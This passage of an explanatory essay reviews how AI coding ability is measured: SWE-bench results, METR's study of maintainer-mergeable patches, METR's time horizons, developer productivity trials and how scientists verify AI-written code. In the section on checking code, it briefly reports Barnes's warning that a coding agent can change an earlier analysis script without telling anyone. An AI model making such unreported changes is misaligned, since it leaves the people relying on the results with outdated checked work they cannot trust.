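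For each task, the model receives the issue and the project as it was before the fix. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests that came with the human fix. The task counts as solved only if those tests pass and the tests for features that already worked still pass. The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit.

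GPT-4 could not read a whole project at once. The June 2023 version that Jimenez and colleagues tested had a limit of 32,768 tokens, so they used a keyword search to choose files that seemed relevant to the issue. To save money, they tried GPT-4 on a random quarter of the tasks, and it solved none. They also tested it with more help.

| What GPT-4 received with the issue | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
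| Files from a keyword search | 574 | 0 (0.00%) |
| The files that the human fix changed | 574 | 10 (1.74%) |
| Only the parts of those files near the human changes | 2,294 | 78 (3.40%) |

GPT-4 had scored 67.0 per cent on HumanEval in OpenAI's test, and Li and Murr got 82.7 per cent from the June 2023 version. GPT-4 solved none of the 574 tasks, which rules out a true success rate above about 0.5 per cent, so bad luck can't explain why it did so much worse on them than on HumanEval.

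The test conditions partly explain GPT-4's poor results. In almost half of the tasks, the keyword search found none of the files that needed changing, which gave GPT-4 little chance. In about 40 per cent, the search found all of them, but GPT-4 still solved none of those tasks. Many patches also had the wrong format. Of the 573 that GPT-4 wrote with the search results, only 85 could be applied to the project's code, and 59 of those needed automatic repairs first. GPT-4 had one attempt and, unlike a coding agent, could not open other files or run the tests.

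GPT-4's patches also failed for reasons other than formatting. Jimenez and colleagues took 76 of the patches it wrote when given the right files and sorted them by test results. Ten solved the issue, 30 had no effect on any test, and 29 fixed nothing and broke something that had worked. The other seven fixed part of the problem, or fixed it and broke something else.

One failure by SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, shows how a small change can depend on the code around it. Sphinx, a documentation generator, ignored a formatting setting in one type of section. SWE-Llama received the full text of the files that the human fix changed. It edited the right function but applied the formatting whether or not the setting was on. A test with the setting off caught the mistake. The human fix copied the way a neighbouring function checked the setting.

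SWE-bench shows little about whether GPT-4 had memorised old fixes. When given the right files, GPT-4 solved 10 of the 513 tasks from before 2023 and none of the 61 from 2023. If its success rate were the same for both groups, it would still fail all 61 about 30 per cent of the time.

Newer models, working as agents, had reached 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the time OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026.

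### Changes that maintainers would merge

A patch that passes the tests may still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or cause problems in a part of the program that the tests don't cover. Maintainers care about all of this, but it is rarely in the bug report, so a programmer has to learn it from the rest of the code or from the maintainers.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a study of this gap (METR, 2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model, and they reviewed each one as they would a real pull request, except that they ignored missing tests.

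The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68 per cent. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent approval got an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

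The size of the gap is less certain than METR's published intervals suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68 per cent were exact. That figure is based on only 47 human fixes, and Wilson's formula gives a range of 54 to 80 per cent for it. The model with 34 per cent approval could therefore have an adjusted score between 43 and 63 per cent.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found a higher share, with overly strict tests in at least 16 per cent of the tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one issue in 27 is compatible with a true share of up to 18 per cent, and maintainers would not always merge a patch that works.

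Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR did not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, because the models had only one attempt. Human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the human fixes in the study had already been through that process.

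In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, introduced a benchmark that scores patches by this standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, argue that models can already write correct code and that the open question is whether they can write good code. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the scoring. An agent works alone on one difficult issue in a real project. Its patch must pass tests the agent can't see and meet criteria written by a maintainer, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

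Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it, the highest score in its comparison. This is close to METR's "roughly half", but METR's figure is the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would accept, for older models and mostly small fixes averaging about 17 lines, whereas Anthropic's is a score on tasks that Cognition chose to challenge current models.

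### The length of task a model can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, defines METR's best-known measure, a model's 50 per cent time horizon, as the time people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

To estimate the horizon, METR first times people with relevant skills on a range of software and research tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

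P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50 per cent, whatever the value of b.

If b is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80 per cent success rate can therefore rely on the model only for tasks up to a quarter as long as its horizon.

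METR first estimated the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and lowered the estimate to 3.5 minutes (METR, 2026). It had run GPT-4 on the new tasks before the model became unavailable.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
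| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

With b at 1, GPT-4 would have completed about one in eighteen tasks that take a person an hour. Yet it solved 12 of Poldrack's 32 problems at the first prompt, and many of those programs would probably take a person much longer than 3.5 minutes to write. Poldrack's grading was more lenient than an automatic test, and several of his problems were standard ones with many published solutions. A horizon measures performance on METR's tasks, so it can be too low or too high for other work.

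Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The rise from 3.5 minutes to 27 hours is a factor of about 460, or almost nine doublings in 44 months, but this is only a rough guide because the tasks changed along the way.

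It may also exaggerate the early progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon lies in this range, where a small difference in ability can change the estimate a lot.

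The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. In January 2026 METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much errors in these times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

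### Work with no automatic check

Time horizons come mostly from tasks that a computer can grade. Some requests are too vague for that, and part of the job is deciding what counts as a good result. METR's November update included a few such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

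Training helps to explain the difference, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a program can check each result immediately. Programs can do this for much of coding and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction works. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving even on tasks that are hard to score, and that on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

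There are too few judgment tasks to support an estimate like the 27 hours, but they show that a long time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how a model will handle an open-ended request.

### Whether programmers finish sooner

A programmer who uses AI has to write prompts, wait, read the code and correct it. To find out whether using AI saves time overall, researchers need to compare it with programming without AI. Random assignment is the best way to do this, because otherwise the programmers who use AI, or the tasks they use it for, may differ from the rest.

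In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues describe an early experiment with 95 freelance programmers. They gave about half of them GitHub Copilot and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 56 per cent less than the 161 minutes the others took. Copilot ran on Codex at the time, so the experiment didn't test GPT-4.

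METR got the opposite result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025. Its 16 participants listed 246 tasks they wanted to do in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, the tasks took 19 per cent longer.

| | Peng and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
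| Programmers | 95 freelancers | 16 experienced contributors |
| Work | One new web server | 246 tasks in projects they knew well |
| Random choice | Which people got AI | Which tasks allowed AI |
| Main AI tools | GitHub Copilot | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Change in time with AI | 56% less | 19% more |
| 95% interval | 21 to 89% less | 2 to 39% more |

Neither interval includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different kinds of work. A simple web server is a common exercise with many public examples, and the freelancers started with an empty file. Copilot could supply much of the code they would otherwise have typed or looked up. The people in METR's trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they often knew where a change belonged and how to make it. They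 also had to meet the standards of large, mature projects. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and reading the rejected ones took time.

METR's later work on merging fits this explanation. Models of that period could pass the tests for around half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but their patches often needed more work before a maintainer would merge them. METR wrote that this made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

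The participants had not noticed the slowdown. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20 per cent. A programmer's impression in 2023 that GPT-4 was saving time is therefore weak evidence that it was.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Participants from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR also considered the data unreliable.

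Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some participants had several agents working at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

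Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the true saving is 25 per cent. If the programmer enters only the other five in the trial, it will find no saving. METR thought its figures probably understated the benefit for this reason. It also thought AI was likely to be speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though the trial can't show by how much.

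### How researchers check the code

In 2023 Poldrack and colleagues wanted a person to validate GPT-4's code, and two years later Bridgeford and colleagues still advised scientists to read and test what a model gives them. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines what scientists actually do. It analyses 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025, most of them by researchers at American universities. Each person described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's output was acceptable.

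Just over half (52.8 per cent) said they had run the code. Others looked at the output or a plot, or read the code. Only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent a review by another person. These shares are probably a little low, because the researchers counted only what people wrote. They did not count someone who reported looking at a plot as having run the code, though that person must have run it. They also took "I tested it" to mean running the code, unless the person clearly described something like unit tests. Even if automated tests were several times more common than reported, they would still not be a normal part of this work.

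Running a program and looking at the result is close to how Poldrack judged success in 2023. This would catch a crash or an absurd number, but it would probably miss a fault like the one in GPT-4's hurdle model, whose predictions looked reasonable. People also did not seem to know how thoroughly they had checked. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they described, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves.

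The survey is more than a year old, and today's agents often write and run tests without being asked, but those tests may add little if the user never reads them. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) suggests that for scientists who work with agents, checking code may be replacing writing it as the slowest step. An agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes, and a person may need days or weeks to check them. Barnes also warns that checked work may not stay correct, because an agent can change a script from the second step of an analysis without telling anyone and leave a result in the eighth step out of date.

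Barnes suggests testing the tests by breaking the program on purpose, which is usually called mutation testing. For example, changing `middle - 1` to `middle` in the corrected median function shown earlier brings back the original mistake with even-length lists. A test that uses only the list 3, 1, 2 still passes, so the programmer learns that the tests need an even-length list.

This method can't show whether a test's expected answer is right. If someone changed the faulty average speed function to divide by three instead of two, its test would fail, as a good test should, even though its expected answer of 50 km/h is wrong.

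OpenAI's results from its own research staff are the best argument for relying less on people. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company looks at research tasks that staff gave its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46 per cent of these without help in October, double the 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users. Staff presumably chose tasks they thought an agent could do, so the rate for all their work could be lower.

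"Without help" means nobody stepped in during the task. Someone still had to check the results afterwards, because only 46 per cent of them were successful.

Whether handing over a task saves time depends on how long that check takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and a failed attempt is useless. With a success rate of 46 per cent, the agent saves an average of 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes, before the time spent on checking. If the check takes half an hour, the person saves 53 minutes on average. If it takes an hour and a half, working without the agent is slightly faster. At the March rate of 23 per cent, the agent saves time only if the check takes less than about 41 minutes.

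The 2023 advice therefore still holds for most scientific code, where nobody knows the right answer in advance and a wrong one can look plausible. It is less convincing for tasks with a trustworthy automatic check, such as a comparison with an older program known to be correct. For those, a person's time is better spent making sure the check is sound than reading every line the agent writes.
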